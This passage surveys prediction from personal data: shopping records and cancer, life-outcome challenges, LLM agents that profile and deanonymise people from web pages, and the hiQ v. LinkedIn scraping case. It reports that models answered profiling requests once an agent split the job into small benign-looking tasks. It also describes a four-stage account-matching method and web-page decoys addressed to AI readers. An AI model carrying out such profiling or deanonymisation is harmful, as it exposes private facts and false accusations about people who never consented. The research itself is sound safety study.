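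Researchers have looked for early signs of cancer in shopping records. Ovarian cancer causes vague symptoms such as bloating and stomach pain, which women often treat with over-the-counter medicines before they see a doctor. In *Association Between Purchase of Over-the-Counter Medications and Ovarian Cancer Diagnosis*, Brewer, Hirst and colleagues (2023) used loyalty-card records from two British retailers, with the cardholders' consent, to compare 153 women who had ovarian cancer with women of similar age who did not. Eight months before diagnosis, the odds of buying pain and indigestion medicines together were 2.9 times as high among the women with cancer.

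This finding is fragile. The pandemic disrupted recruitment, so the researchers had to fill 306 places in the comparison group by reusing the records of only 77 women. When they adjusted for other differences between the groups, the increase in joint purchases was no longer significant. A weaker link remained for indigestion medicine alone, nine months before diagnosis. The best AUC for indigestion medicine, 0.65, came from purchases 13 months before diagnosis. One would expect the signal to strengthen as the disease advanced, as it did for depression, so a peak that early may be partly chance.

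In a larger study, *Cancer loyalty card study-2 (CLOCS-2)*, Toopchiani, Codling and colleagues (2026) plan to recruit 1,450 people with one of ten cancers and 1,450 without cancer, and to examine up to six years of their purchases at Boots and Tesco. Recruitment began in February 2026 and should run until January 2028. If the results are good enough, the researchers hope to define a level of purchases at which a shopper would get a message advising them to see a doctor.

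### Events years ahead

Predictions become much less accurate when the event has not yet begun. The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues organised and described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). It used data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. The study had collected 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families between the child's birth and the age of nine, including interviews with parents and teachers, psychological tests and observations of the home. Participants tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family was evicted and whether a parent lost a job.

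Researchers in 160 teams submitted predictions. The organisers gave them the outcomes for half of the families to learn from and scored them on families whose outcomes they had withheld. This was easier than real forecasting, in which nobody's outcome is known yet. The score was

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is a family's actual outcome, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average outcome among the families used for training. A team that predicted the average for everyone would score 0, and perfect predictions would score 1. The best scores were about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes.

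A simple model did almost as well with four variables: the mother's ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes. More ingenious methods would therefore probably not have helped much with the same data.

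The 4,242 families may have been too few. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility with official records on the entire Dutch population aged 18 to 45, about six million people. The 147 participating researchers tried to predict who would have a child in the next three years, a question that suits a comparison with Target. Some used a survey of 1,382 people, and some of them also used the official records, which covered income, education, housing and family ties but not medical treatment.

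| | Best model using official records | Best model using the survey |
|---|---|---|
| People who had a child | 15% | 22% |
| Precision | 55% | 91% |
| Recall | 64% | 66% |
| F1 (combines precision and recall; 1 is perfect) | 0.59 | 0.76 |

Part of the small survey's advantage came from its higher share of parents. After Sivak and colleagues corrected for that, its F1 fell to 0.63, still no worse than that of the government records, which covered millions of people over decades. The survey had asked people whether they intended to have a child and when. A model using only the answer to this question reached an F1 of 0.64, and most of the models that researchers submitted for the survey did not beat it.

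Two more advanced AI models, a fine-tuned language model and a neural network built for sequences of life events, both reached an F1 of 0.57 on the official records, slightly below a conventional method based on decision trees. Sivak and colleagues also simulated the role of chance in conception, miscarriage and failed contraception. They estimated that even a model given perfect information about people's ages, partners and intentions would reach an F1 of only about 0.86 to 0.96. The best models fell well short of that range, so better data could still improve their predictions.

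In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) rewrote the life histories of about 65,000 people in a German survey as text and trained a language model on them. Given a person's history up to a random point, the model correctly predicted the next recorded event 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the best conventional model. It correctly predicted both the event and the person's age at the time in 35.3% of cases, compared with 15.0% for the best competing model.

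Most of the improvement was therefore in timing. The task is also easier than the Dutch one, because some event is certain to come next and the model only has to predict which one and when. Many events follow almost automatically from earlier ones, as the end of military service follows its start. The result shows that language models can find patterns in a life history that older methods miss, but is not evidence that they can predict an eviction.

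### Why the present is easier to detect

A pregnancy or a tumour already affects what a person feels and buys, so a model can infer it from these effects. An event that has not begun has had no effects yet, so a model can only estimate its probability from conditions that make it more or less likely, and anything that happens in the meantime can change the outcome.

In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) investigated why life outcomes are hard to predict by interviewing 40 families from the Fragile Families study, many of whose children had grades far from the prediction. Bella had a stable childhood with two working parents. After the algorithms' last data were collected, her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Bella struggled at school and eventually dropped out. Charles, who attended school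 online, had a bad term because he moved to the basement and played video games there. His grade average was 1.75, compared with a predicted 3.15, and it recovered once his mother sent him back upstairs.

In other cases, the important fact existed early enough to be used in the prediction, but the survey didn't record it. An elderly neighbour got a girl called Lola ready for school every morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities. No survey variable covered the neighbour's help, and Lola's grades were better than predicted.

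Lundberg and colleagues divide the average squared error of any prediction into two parts. Irreducible error is the variation among people who look identical in the data, such as Bella and a girl with the same record whose father lived. No algorithm can remove it without different data. Learning error is the gap between the model's prediction and the true average for such people. Recording more facts about each person reduces irreducible error, but it also leaves fewer people who share the same facts, which makes the averages harder to learn. With 12,942 yes-or-no variables, there would be far more possible combinations than people who have ever lived.

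### Acting on an event that has not happened

A prediction about someone's future is harder to disprove than a claim about her present. A woman whom a shop wrongly labels pregnant can show that the label is false. If a landlord's software rates a tenant as likely to miss her rent next year, she can prove that she has always paid, but not that she will keep paying. If the landlord turns her away, nobody will learn whether she would have paid. If he accepts her and she pays every month, that still does not refute a prediction that she had a 30% chance of missing a payment. Testing whether the software's percentages are right would require results for many tenants, which she is unlikely to have.

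Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. For example, companies have sold predictions about which workers will resign, and an employer who expects a worker to resign may stop training her, which gives her a reason to leave.

Greater accuracy would solve only part of the problem. Suppose an employer obtained the best predictions from the Dutch official records and refused to promote anyone predicted to have a child within three years. About 45 of every 100 people passed over would have no child in that time. The other 55 would lose a promotion because of a child who, in most cases, had not yet been conceived. A better model would spare more of the 45, but the employer would treat the 55 just as unfairly.

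Lenders, insurers and doctors have always acted on probabilities and could hardly work otherwise, which is a good reply to anyone who objects to all prediction. It does not justify every use, because some mistakes do more harm than others. Wrongly refusing a family a flat may harm it far more than wrongly offering it help with its rent. Weak predictions can also fail when the purpose is to help. In the Fragile Families Challenge, the errors for eviction were largest for the families who were evicted, so a programme that relied on the predictions would have missed many of the people it was meant to help.

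The case for prediction is strongest in medicine. Brewer and colleagues report that 93% of women survive for five years when doctors find ovarian cancer at the earliest stage, compared with 20% at the latest stage. A false alarm would cause worry and a visit to the doctor, but tests could then show whether the woman had cancer, without a wait of years.

That benefit is still only a possibility. Ovarian cancer is so rare that most women who received an alert would not have it, and Britain does not currently recommend population-wide screening for it, even with medical tests. Purchases of indigestion remedies were also a stronger signal of late-stage cancer, when treatment is less likely to succeed. Brewer and colleagues argue that finding even advanced cancer somewhat sooner could give patients more options.

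The effect of a prediction also depends on who receives it. A score that prompts a woman to see her doctor could lead an insurer to avoid insuring her. Eichstaedt and colleagues warn that an algorithm may turn ordinary posts into protected health information, and that people may change what they write if they think someone is analysing it. Even a message intended for the patient could reach someone else, because families often share a loyalty card. In the new British study, researchers will not request a shared card's records unless the registered cardholder also joins. A future alert service would have to decide whether to write to the cardholder or to the person who might be ill.

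## Language models and agents that profile people from public web pages

Each of the models described so far could predict only one trait, and building it required data on people whose trait was already known. Kosinski and colleagues used volunteers who had stated their politics, and Target used its baby registry to estimate which other shoppers were pregnant. A large language model does not need such a list. It has learned from an enormous amount of text how people of different ages, places and occupations tend to write, so a user can give it a few paragraphs by a stranger and ask about almost any trait.

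Staab and colleagues drew attention to this kind of profiling in 2023 with the example of a short online comment, which *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) retells. The writer complains about always getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a hook turn and about the price of "34d", and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. A language model can infer that the writer is a woman aged 45 to 50 who lives in Melbourne. A hook turn is a right turn that drivers begin from the left-hand side of the road, and central Melbourne is well known for it. 34D is a bra size, and *Twin Peaks* first ran in 1990 and 1991, when the writer was presumably at school.

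None of these steps is certain, since a man might be shopping for his wife and a younger woman might have seen repeats. A well-informed reader from Melbourne could make the same guesses, which seems to support premise 3, that an inference adds only reasoning to lawful inputs. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, agree with Staab and colleagues that language models do not necessarily detect more than a skilled investigator. The models threaten privacy mainly because they do the same work at a much lower cost.

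### Agents that search, link and check

In the Melbourne example, someone gives the model the text, but an agent finds the text itself. An agent is a language model that can use tools such as web search, read the results and decide what to do next, over many steps and without further instructions.

Chen and colleagues built IcebergExplorer, an agent that imitates a curious stranger who knows only someone's full name and main affiliation, such as a university. In each round it searches the web, discards results that look irrelevant or repetitive, reads the remaining pages and photographs, and checks that they are about the right person. It then adds new facts to a file, corrects or deletes old ones, looks for gaps and begins another round.

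Some of the facts in such a file appear word for word on a web page. The agent infers others from a single text, as in the Melbourne example, and some only by combining several sources, none of which contains the conclusion. The agent therefore both gathers stated facts and infers new ones, two activities that Mireshghallah and Li distinguish, and it can use the results of one to guide the other.

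The researchers first tested the agent on 30 consenting authors of papers at a computer science conference, and checked its findings by hand. They compared several versions of it with ordinary chatbots and with human experts:

| | Facts found per person | Share correct | Minutes per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 |
| Agent using GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 |
| Agent using GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 |
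| GPT-4o with search and reasoning, but no agent | 9 | 92% | 5 |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 |

All three versions of the agent found at least four times as many facts as the experts, but the experts made no mistakes. The Gemini version was 93% accurate, which left about seven false statements in each person's file, and the GPT-4.1 version left about 21. The experts spent only 18 minutes on each person, so the test did not measure what they could have found in a day.

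Chen and colleagues summarise their results as over 90% accuracy within ten minutes for under $3, but the version that cost under $3 used Gemini and took 21 minutes. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and have since been overtaken by newer ones, so these figures probably understate what an agent can do now.

Academics are also unusually easy to profile, because they publish under their own names and their employers keep pages about them. The researchers therefore ran a second test on 30 volunteers of various ages and occupations, who checked the results. The agent found about 68 facts per person, and the volunteers judged 92% of them correct. One volunteer had a social media account about a hobby. No single post revealed much, but from the whole history the agent inferred the volunteer's weekly journey between two cities, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth, all of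 which the volunteer confirmed.

Such profiles have commercial value. The researchers used them to write job suggestions, product recommendations and titles for posts, then asked the volunteers to choose between the results and versions written with less information. The volunteers preferred the versions based on the agent's findings in 70% to 97% of comparisons.

Three-quarters of the participants discovered information that someone else had published without their consent, and all of them said they could not control it. In the first test, many of the facts came from academic and educational websites. Premise 1, that the person gave up the information voluntarily, is therefore weak for much of what an agent reads. In a separate survey, 60 people found conclusions drawn from many sources more invasive than facts that a simple search would reveal. But they disagreed widely about whether investigating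 someone's public information invades their privacy, so many people outside the courts support premise 2.

### Naming the person behind an account

Many people write under a pseudonym so that readers cannot connect their posts to them. Deanonymisation means linking such an account, or a record without a name, to a named person. Researchers have long been able to do this with data organised in tables. Lermen and colleagues cite Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, birth date and gender together uniquely identify 87% of Americans. Narayanan and Shmatikov later matched anonymised Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film website IMDb. Ordinary posts are not organised this way, so a person had to read them, and few accounts were worth the effort.

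To test whether an agent could do the reading, Lermen and colleagues selected 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, usernames and identifying links, and asked the agent to identify the person. It correctly identified 226 users, a recall of 67%. It named the wrong person in 25 cases, for a precision of 90%, and usually declined to guess in the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. On two smaller groups of Reddit users, recall was 25% to 52% and precision 72% to 90%.

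The researchers acknowledge that these users were easier to identify than most people with pseudonyms. Someone who links to a LinkedIn profile isn't trying to hide and may freely mention an employer or project. The Likes study had the same weakness.

Another test drew on interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, which the AI company Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent examined 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, and proposed names for 11. The researchers judged nine of these names correct and two wrong, but they could not be sure, because they could check only by comparing each interview with the named scientist's public record.

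An agent that searches the whole web is hard to study in detail, so Lermen and colleagues also built a method for matching two fixed lists of profiles. It has four stages:

1. **Extract.** A language model turns each person's posts into a summary of interests, background and style.
2. **Search.** The method converts the summaries into lists of numbers and finds the profiles with the most similar numbers.
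3. **Reason.** A model compares the best candidates and picks the likeliest one.
4. **Calibrate.** The method assigns a confidence to each match and makes no guess when confidence is low.

The best result across the tests was 68% recall at 90% precision, compared with nearly 0% for the best method without a language model. At 99% precision, the method still linked 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile, against 0.1% for an adaptation of the Netflix technique. Most of that improvement came from the third stage, since the first two alone linked only 4.4%. On the harder task of matching the same person's accounts in different Reddit film communities, the full method reached only 2.8%.

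Most of these tests assumed that everyone on the first list also appeared on the second, which a real attacker could not count on. Suppose someone runs the method on 10,000 accounts, only 100 of which belong to people on the list of known names. It would correctly identify about 45 of those 100. In the test at 99% precision, it named a wrong person for about 0.5% of accounts. At the same rate, the 9,900 accounts without a match would produce about 45 wrong names, and precision would fall from 99% to about 50%. The base rate matters here as much as it does for predictions of sexual orientation or pregnancy.

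### Agents against private investigators

Three of the same researchers then worked on *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), which compared an agent with professional investigators. The agent could use only sources that anyone can query online, and it was asked intrusive questions about consenting volunteers' families, relationships and homes. The agent and three investigators answered 88 questions about seven volunteers, according to a Chinese report on the study, 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026). The investigators could use their usual professional tools and AI.

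The investigators spent about four hours on each person and answered 55% of the questions correctly, at an average cost of $284. The agent reached the same score for $16. With an average of $70 to spend, it answered 78% correctly. It also answered 15 questions that none of the investigators could, according to Antipov (2026) in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, a Russian news report on the study.

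The sample was only seven volunteers, and the conditions favoured the agent. Investigators often interview witnesses, visit places and consult offline records, and the rules allowed none of this. The result is good evidence that the agent was cheaper at desk research, but it does not show that an agent could replace an investigator who is free to use those other methods.

In the second, larger part of the study, the agent wrote dossiers on about 140 volunteers, starting from each person's name and enough information to rule out other people with the same name. The average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100. Eighty-nine volunteers read theirs in full and completed a questionnaire. They rated the dossiers' accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average, and the median reader estimated that a person would need 30 hours to produce something similar.

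That estimate may be unreliable because most volunteers had presumably never investigated anyone. Those who finished a long report about themselves may also differ from those who did not. Even so, the readers knew better than anyone what they had kept private, and the median number of findings that surprised them was 11. Twenty-seven per cent thought the information could seriously harm them or people close to them.

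Some of these findings were facts that a patient reader could have come across. Others were inferences in the strict sense:

- The agent put together the dates of a volunteer's two relationships and found that they overlapped. The volunteer confirmed that this revealed an affair.
- It deduced one man's home address from a clue in the name of his e-mail domain. He did not think that the address was recorded anywhere on the internet.
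- It linked a woman to her father, an army colonel, although neither had ever written publicly that they were related.
- It found that another volunteer's father had disappeared years earlier, which most of the volunteer's friends did not know.

According to Antipov, one dossier also contained information about a relative in a psychiatric institution. Investigating one person can therefore expose other people's sensitive attributes. The volunteers had agreed to take part, but a relative or former partner may have published nothing and may never learn that the dossier exists.

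Some of the dossiers' sources were also public only in a loose sense. Antipov reports that the sources included commercial databases and services that search past data leaks. Anyone can query a leak-search service, but its records reached the internet through theft or carelessness. Premise 4 covers only lawfully obtained information, and it is doubtful that leaked records qualify. If they do not, the defence of profiling from public data would cover only some sentences in a dossier, and a reader might be unable to tell which.

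### Mistakes in a convincing document

According to both press reports, about 97% of the readers found at least one error in their dossier. Antipov adds that a detailed check of 20 dossiers found about 3% of statements false and left another 2% unresolved. The 97% and 3% figures can both be true because a long dossier contains many claims. If each claim has a 3% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a dossier with only 115 claims has a 97% chance of containing at least one error.

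Some errors were harmless, as when the agent found a Facebook account that a family had made for its cat and took the cat for the volunteer's sister. In another dossier, it wrongly accused a participant of exaggerating their achievements, a claim the participant said could end a career. 爱范儿 reports that readers considered 13% of the false statements they assessed capable of serious harm. On these figures, a dossier with 300 claims, 3% of them false, would contain about nine false statements, about one of them potentially serious.

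A reader would have difficulty spotting that one statement. A model such as Target's gives each shopper a score, which reminds the user that the answer may be wrong, whereas a dossier gives full sentences, names and dates. If an employer recognises the applicant's correct old school and former address, the employer will tend to believe the paragraph about invented achievements too. The applicant could easily refute the false paragraph but would have to know it existed. The volunteers caught the errors only because the researchers showed them the dossiers.

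An agent can also harm people by misidentifying them. In the Hacker News test, the agent attributed 25 accounts to people who had not written the posts. If an account has posted threats or insulted a government, the person wrongly linked to it may lose a job or receive a visit from the police. Greater accuracy would reduce this risk but increase the risk that the agent correctly names someone who had good reason to hide.

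### What it costs to look someone up

In 2023, before these studies, Schneier on Security's *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (2023) argued that the need for human labour had always limited spying and that AI would remove the limit. The 2026 studies supply prices for part of that forecast:

| Task | Cost per person | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Try to name the person behind an account | $1 to $4 | Lermen and colleagues |
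| Collect about 96 facts about a named academic | Under $3 | Chen and colleagues |
| Answer 55% of intrusive questions, using an agent | $16 | Paleka and colleagues |
| Answer 55% of intrusive questions, using an investigator | $284 | Paleka and colleagues |
| Write a full dossier, using an agent | About $100 | Paleka and colleagues |

The investigators charged an average of $72 an hour. If the volunteers' estimate of 30 hours is right, a comparable dossier by a person would cost about $2,200. For a large company with 10,000 job applicants, dossiers on everyone would take 300,000 hours, or a year's work for about 150 investigators, and cost almost $22 million, so no company would order them. The agent's dossiers would cost $1 million, which is still a lot for a round of hiring. But the company could first run a $3 search on everyone and then order full dossiers on the 300 applicants who looked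 most interesting or most worrying. The total would be about $60,000, or $6 an applicant.

Practical obscurity protected these applicants because each of them was too unimportant to investigate. The scattered information is still as hard for a person to find as before, but an agent can now do the searching. Falling prices may weaken the legal argument based on practical obscurity, since the U.S. Supreme Court relied partly on the expense of compiling Charles Medico's record. The argument from contextual integrity would be unaffected because it does not depend on cost.

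A stalker obsessed with one person needs only one profile, so he does not depend on economies of scale. In 1999 the data broker Docusearch charged $109 for Amy Boyer's work address alone. An agent now produces a 12,800-word dossier for about the same amount, not adjusted for inflation. Boyer's estate could sue the broker that sold her address. When a stalker runs an agent himself, there is no broker to sue, and the closest equivalent is the company that supplies the model.

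Companies are starting to turn the technique into products. In September 2026, Lacsina reported in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* that the face recognition company Clearview was testing a tool that uses a photograph match to find a person's possible addresses, employers, aliases, associates and social media accounts. A user of such a tool would not need to know the person's name.

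People who leave few traces or have very common names still have some protection. How much is unclear, because all of these studies relied on volunteers or on people who had already made themselves easy to find.

### Cleaning up text and planting decoys

Removing identifying details before publishing is the obvious defence, but removing only some of them may not be enough. Lermen and colleagues stripped names, usernames and revealing links from the Hacker News profiles, and their agent still identified two-thirds of the users. However, they deliberately left in details such as institutions, interests and the names of acquaintances to keep the task difficult but possible, so the result doesn't show how well careful anonymisation works. The Anthropic interviews are better evidence, because the company had partially redacted them to protect the scientists. The scientists' descriptions of their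 own research were still enough to identify some of them.

Lermen and colleagues also cite research in which even sophisticated anonymization methods left identifying clues in the meaning of the text. A scientist who describes an unusual experiment in an interview reveals her identity, but removing the experiment would remove the reason to read the interview. After the Netflix study, researchers concluded that the only effective protection was generally not to release such data. That advice is much harder to follow for online conversation, because people would have to withhold the posts that make up their communities.

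Deleting old posts offers limited protection. Chen and colleagues point out that archives, caches and copies on other sites often preserve a page after its author removes it. Much of the material is also on pages the person doesn't control, such as a university's announcement of a prize.

Decoys are meant to mislead the agent instead. Paleka and colleagues tested them on one volunteer by planting false but reversible details online, including an altered birth year and home town and a thank-you to an imaginary girlfriend in a research paper. 爱范儿 reports that the agent compared its sources and noted in the dossier that the person seemed to be practising deliberate mild obfuscation. Only the imaginary girlfriend had any effect, which was to make the agent spend 5% more of its budget. One volunteer is weak evidence, and bolder lies might work better. But they would also mislead friends and employers,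 and detecting them reveals to the agent that the person has something to hide.

Another decoy is text on a personal page that tells any AI reading it to abandon its task or that supplies invented facts. Chen and colleagues tried both against four models. They counted a defence as successful if the agent produced unusable output or recorded a false fact. The success rate was 0% in almost every test and never exceeded 0.23%.

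Publishers can do more than individuals to limit profiling, at least on future pages. Chen and colleagues suggest that organisations use initials in award announcements that don't need full names, and remove the hidden data that cameras and software attach to files. Seven of the 49 photographs that one version of their agent collected still carried such data, in some cases including the location. These measures would make profiling less productive but would not prevent it, and the researchers did not test how much they would help.

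### When a model should refuse

The companies that supply the models could train them to refuse to profile people. In a questionnaire at the end of the study by Paleka and colleagues, 42% of participants said AI assistants should usually refuse to profile a person, and 14% said they should usually help. The researchers kept the details of their agent private. They also want AI companies to test models for invasive profiling before release, as the companies do for cyberattack capabilities.

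Refusals have so far been inconsistent. In the first test by Chen and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 70% of requests when it could not search the web and none when it could search and reason. Google's "deep research" product, which uses the same model, refused every request. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 3% of requests when it ran inside IcebergExplorer.

The models probably comply because the agent divides the job into small tasks. Each task, such as judging whether a page is relevant or extracting facts from a paragraph, looks like ordinary office work, even though a request to investigate a named stranger would look suspicious. Chen and colleagues instructed the models to refuse privacy-related tasks, and tested the instruction at four stages of the process with each of four models. The refusal rate was 0% in every combination except one, in which GPT-4o refused about 7% of the time.

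Some partial refusals may still help an attacker. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) examined 17 requests to target individuals, ranging from identifying anonymous accounts to predicting who would attend a protest. When asked to classify people's politics on a large scale, ChatGPT described suitable methods but declined to write a program to run them. A user with some technical skill could write that program, so counting this answer as a refusal would overstate the protection.

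A company could address the problem of small tasks by looking for suspicious patterns across all of a customer's requests, but it could not do this for a model that people download and run on their own computers. Qwen3 Coder, the downloadable model in the test by Chen and colleagues, was much weaker than the others, finding about 19 facts per person with 78% accuracy, but downloadable models have improved a great deal since then.

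A blanket refusal would also block people who want to investigate themselves. Chen and colleagues used their agent's reports to help several volunteers ask websites and publishers to erase information about them. The requests got the original pages removed, along with copies that had appeared elsewhere. A profile request that gives a model only a name does not show whether it comes from that person or from a stranger.

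## hiQ v. LinkedIn: predicting resignations from public profiles

LinkedIn is a professional networking site whose members list their jobs, education and skills. Members choose who can see their profiles, and may make them public so that recruiters can find them. hiQ Labs, founded in 2012, used these public profiles to predict which workers were likely to leave their employers. In 2017 the two companies went to court over hiQ's scraping, the automated copying of data from web pages. The dispute lasted more than five years and produced the best-known American rulings on whether a company may copy web pages that anyone can read.

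### What hiQ sold

hiQ's software collected names, job titles, work histories and skills. Judge Berzon (2022), in *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation*, describes two products that hiQ made from them. Skill Mapper summarised the skills of a client's workforce. Keeper used a predictive algorithm to identify the employees whom other companies were most likely to recruit. hiQ's clients included eBay, Capital One and GoDaddy. Berzon does not explain how the algorithm worked or how often it was right.

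According to hiQ, employers could use Keeper to offer bonuses or training to people they wanted to keep. But an employer who suspects that someone is leaving might instead restrict her access to sensitive information or dismiss her.

Suppose Maria adds two skills and a new course to her public profile, where anyone can read them, including her manager. She has not said publicly that she is thinking of leaving, and she may not have decided. Keeper would use those entries to estimate whether she intends to leave, then sell the estimate to her employer, the last party she would want to have it. In Nissenbaum's terms, both the type of information and the condition for sharing it have changed.

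LinkedIn had some evidence that members cared about this. Its "Do Not Broadcast" setting stops the site from notifying a member's connections when she changes her profile, although the change still appears on her page. More than 50 million members had used the setting, including about 20% of active users who updated their profiles in the year to July 2017. A scraper that compares copies of a page over time could still detect the change, so Keeper might rate an employee as more likely to leave even though she had chosen not to announce it.

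### A dispute between two companies

In May 2017 LinkedIn sent hiQ a letter demanding that it stop scraping and saying that LinkedIn had put technical barriers in place. hiQ sued two weeks later. It asked the court to declare the scraping lawful and to stop LinkedIn from blocking it, arguing among other things that LinkedIn was unlawfully interfering with hiQ's client contracts. LinkedIn later brought counterclaims.

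None of the employees whom Keeper scored was a party to the case, and neither company asked the court to decide whether hiQ had wronged those employees. LinkedIn raised its members' privacy to argue that its own business would suffer, because it would lose their goodwill if hiQ continued.

LinkedIn also had a commercial motive. It was developing Talent Insights, a product similar to Skill Mapper, and its employees had attended hiQ's conferences. The Northern District of California's later ruling in *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2022) quotes an email from a LinkedIn marketing director who welcomed the prospect of "knocking out the competition". LinkedIn sent its letter about a month after that email.

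### Why the courts found the privacy interest weak

hiQ asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects one side until the court decides the case. To get one, a company normally has to show that it will probably win. If it would suffer much more than its opponent without the order, however, federal courts in California require it only to raise "serious questions" about the law. Members' privacy thus became one item in a comparison of the two companies' hardships. On the other side was hiQ's claim that it would go out of business without LinkedIn's data.

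In *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. Linkedin Corporation* (2017), Judge Chen granted the injunction, ordering LinkedIn to stop blocking hiQ from public profiles. He accepted that LinkedIn's concerns had some merit but discounted them for several reasons. Members might choose the Do Not Broadcast setting only to avoid sending their contacts too many notifications. LinkedIn had produced only three complaints about outside companies collecting members' data, and none mentioned hiQ.

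LinkedIn's own conduct also counted against it. Its Recruiter product let subscribers follow members and receive alerts when their profiles changed. Chen quoted marketing material that told recruiters members "don't know you're following them". LinkedIn said that Recruiter sent no alerts about members who had chosen Do Not Broadcast, and Berzon later accepted this, but the product still made it hard for LinkedIn to claim that it was protecting members' privacy.

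Berzon upheld the injunction on appeal and agreed that members' expectations of privacy were "uncertain at best". She added that employers could look at public profiles themselves, and that employees could hide their profiles if they were worried. She also relied on LinkedIn's privacy policy, which warns members that others may see what they post. Chen had been more sceptical of such policies because few people read them.

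Some of this reasoning is persuasive. Premise 1, that the person gave the information up voluntarily, fits a public LinkedIn profile better than it fits almost anything else considered so far, since members write profiles for strangers to read. But the lack of complaints proves little, because an employee whose manager stopped promoting her after reading a Keeper report would probably never learn that the report existed.

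Practical obscurity weakens the point that employers could look for themselves. A manager may check one profile after an argument, but no manager will compare yesterday's and today's profiles for 5,000 employees by hand. Employees who followed the advice to hide their profiles would also hide them from other employers. Neither judge considered separately whether members who did not object to having their profiles read might still object to predictions based on them.

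Even so, the courts did not adopt premise 2, that people have no privacy interest in exposed information. Chen wrote that a public setting does not mean a member wants third parties to use the data "for all purposes", and Berzon quoted him. She held only that, on the evidence so far, any remaining privacy interest was too weak to outweigh the threat to hiQ's survival.

Later evidence suggested that LinkedIn's letter was not the only threat to hiQ's business. In early 2017, before the letter, LinkedIn's general defences against scrapers sometimes blocked 99% or more of hiQ's requests. hiQ also had less than six months of cash left and was struggling to renew contracts, although it maintained that it was a thriving start-up about to raise more money.

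### Access and the anti-hacking law

LinkedIn's main defence was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the 1984 federal anti-hacking law. It punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization", or exceeds the access they have, and obtains information by doing so. Victims can also sue. LinkedIn argued that its letter had withdrawn hiQ's permission, so any further scraping was illegal and all of hiQ's state-law claims failed.

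Chen doubted this. He compared LinkedIn to a shop that displays a sign in its window and then tries to forbid one passer-by from looking at it. He warned that LinkedIn's reading would let a political campaign ban particular journalists from its website and make their visits a crime. He thought the Act should generally apply only when a website owner used something like a password.

The appeals court agreed in *Hiq Labs, Inc. v. Linkedin Corporation* (Berzon and Wallace, 2019). Berzon wrote the main opinion, and Wallace joined it but was concerned that companies were appealing preliminary injunctions to get an early view of the whole case. In 2021, the U.S. Supreme Court set the judgment aside and told the appeals court to reconsider it in light of *Van Buren v. United States*, which the Supreme Court had just decided.

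Van Buren was a police sergeant who took money to look up a licence plate in a law enforcement database. The U.S. Supreme Court held that he had not violated the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database and the Act does not cover permitted access for an improper purpose. The Court described the test as whether the "gates" to a computer, or to part of it, are up or down for that person.

In April 2022 Berzon concluded that this reasoning supported hiQ. She divided computers into three kinds: those open to everyone, those that require permission the user has, and those that require permission the user lacks. The gates test applies to the last two. A public web page has no gate, so it makes little sense to say a visitor entered without authorisation.

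She distinguished an earlier case in which Power Ventures kept collecting data from Facebook after receiving a similar letter, because those profiles were behind a password. She also thought that courts should read the CFAA narrowly where its meaning is in doubt, because it is mainly a criminal law. She concluded provisionally that scraping data open to everyone will "likely" not violate the Act.

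The ruling concerns how a company gets data and leaves open what it may infer from that data. The CFAA analysis would have been the same if hiQ had only counted the accountants living in Ohio. Someone who guessed a password and inferred nothing would be in a worse legal position than hiQ. Van Buren's case also shows the separation between access and use, since he escaped liability under the CFAA although he had looked up a stranger's details for money.

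The decision therefore supports the argument from public availability by helping to show that the inputs were lawful, at least under one statute. It does not support premise 3, that an inference adds only reasoning to the inputs, and it gives little support to premise 4, that anyone who has lawfully obtained information may freely use and share it. Berzon noted that people harmed by scraping might still sue for breach of contract, copyright infringement, breach of privacy or trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property, such as a computer server).

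### hiQ's defeat on contract

By then hiQ could no longer use the injunction it had won. Its investors had withdrawn, all its employees had left, and it had wound down its operations in 2018. Judge Chen dissolved the injunction in August 2022 because hiQ no longer had a business to protect.

Three months later Chen turned to LinkedIn's User Agreement, which banned scraping and false identities. hiQ had accepted it when it bought advertising and subscriptions. hiQ argued that the agreement was ambiguous because it also contained a warning to members that others could "see, copy and use" what they shared. Chen disagreed, reasoning that warning members that someone may copy their data does not give companies permission to copy it by means the agreement prohibited.

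The judge found that hiQ had broken the agreement by scraping profiles and through fake accounts, which contractors working under its instructions had created to check the identities of its clients' employees. He held hiQ liable without a trial only for the fake accounts. He did not do so for the scraping because LinkedIn might have known about it since 2014, and a jury could have found that LinkedIn had given up its right to object by tolerating hiQ for years.

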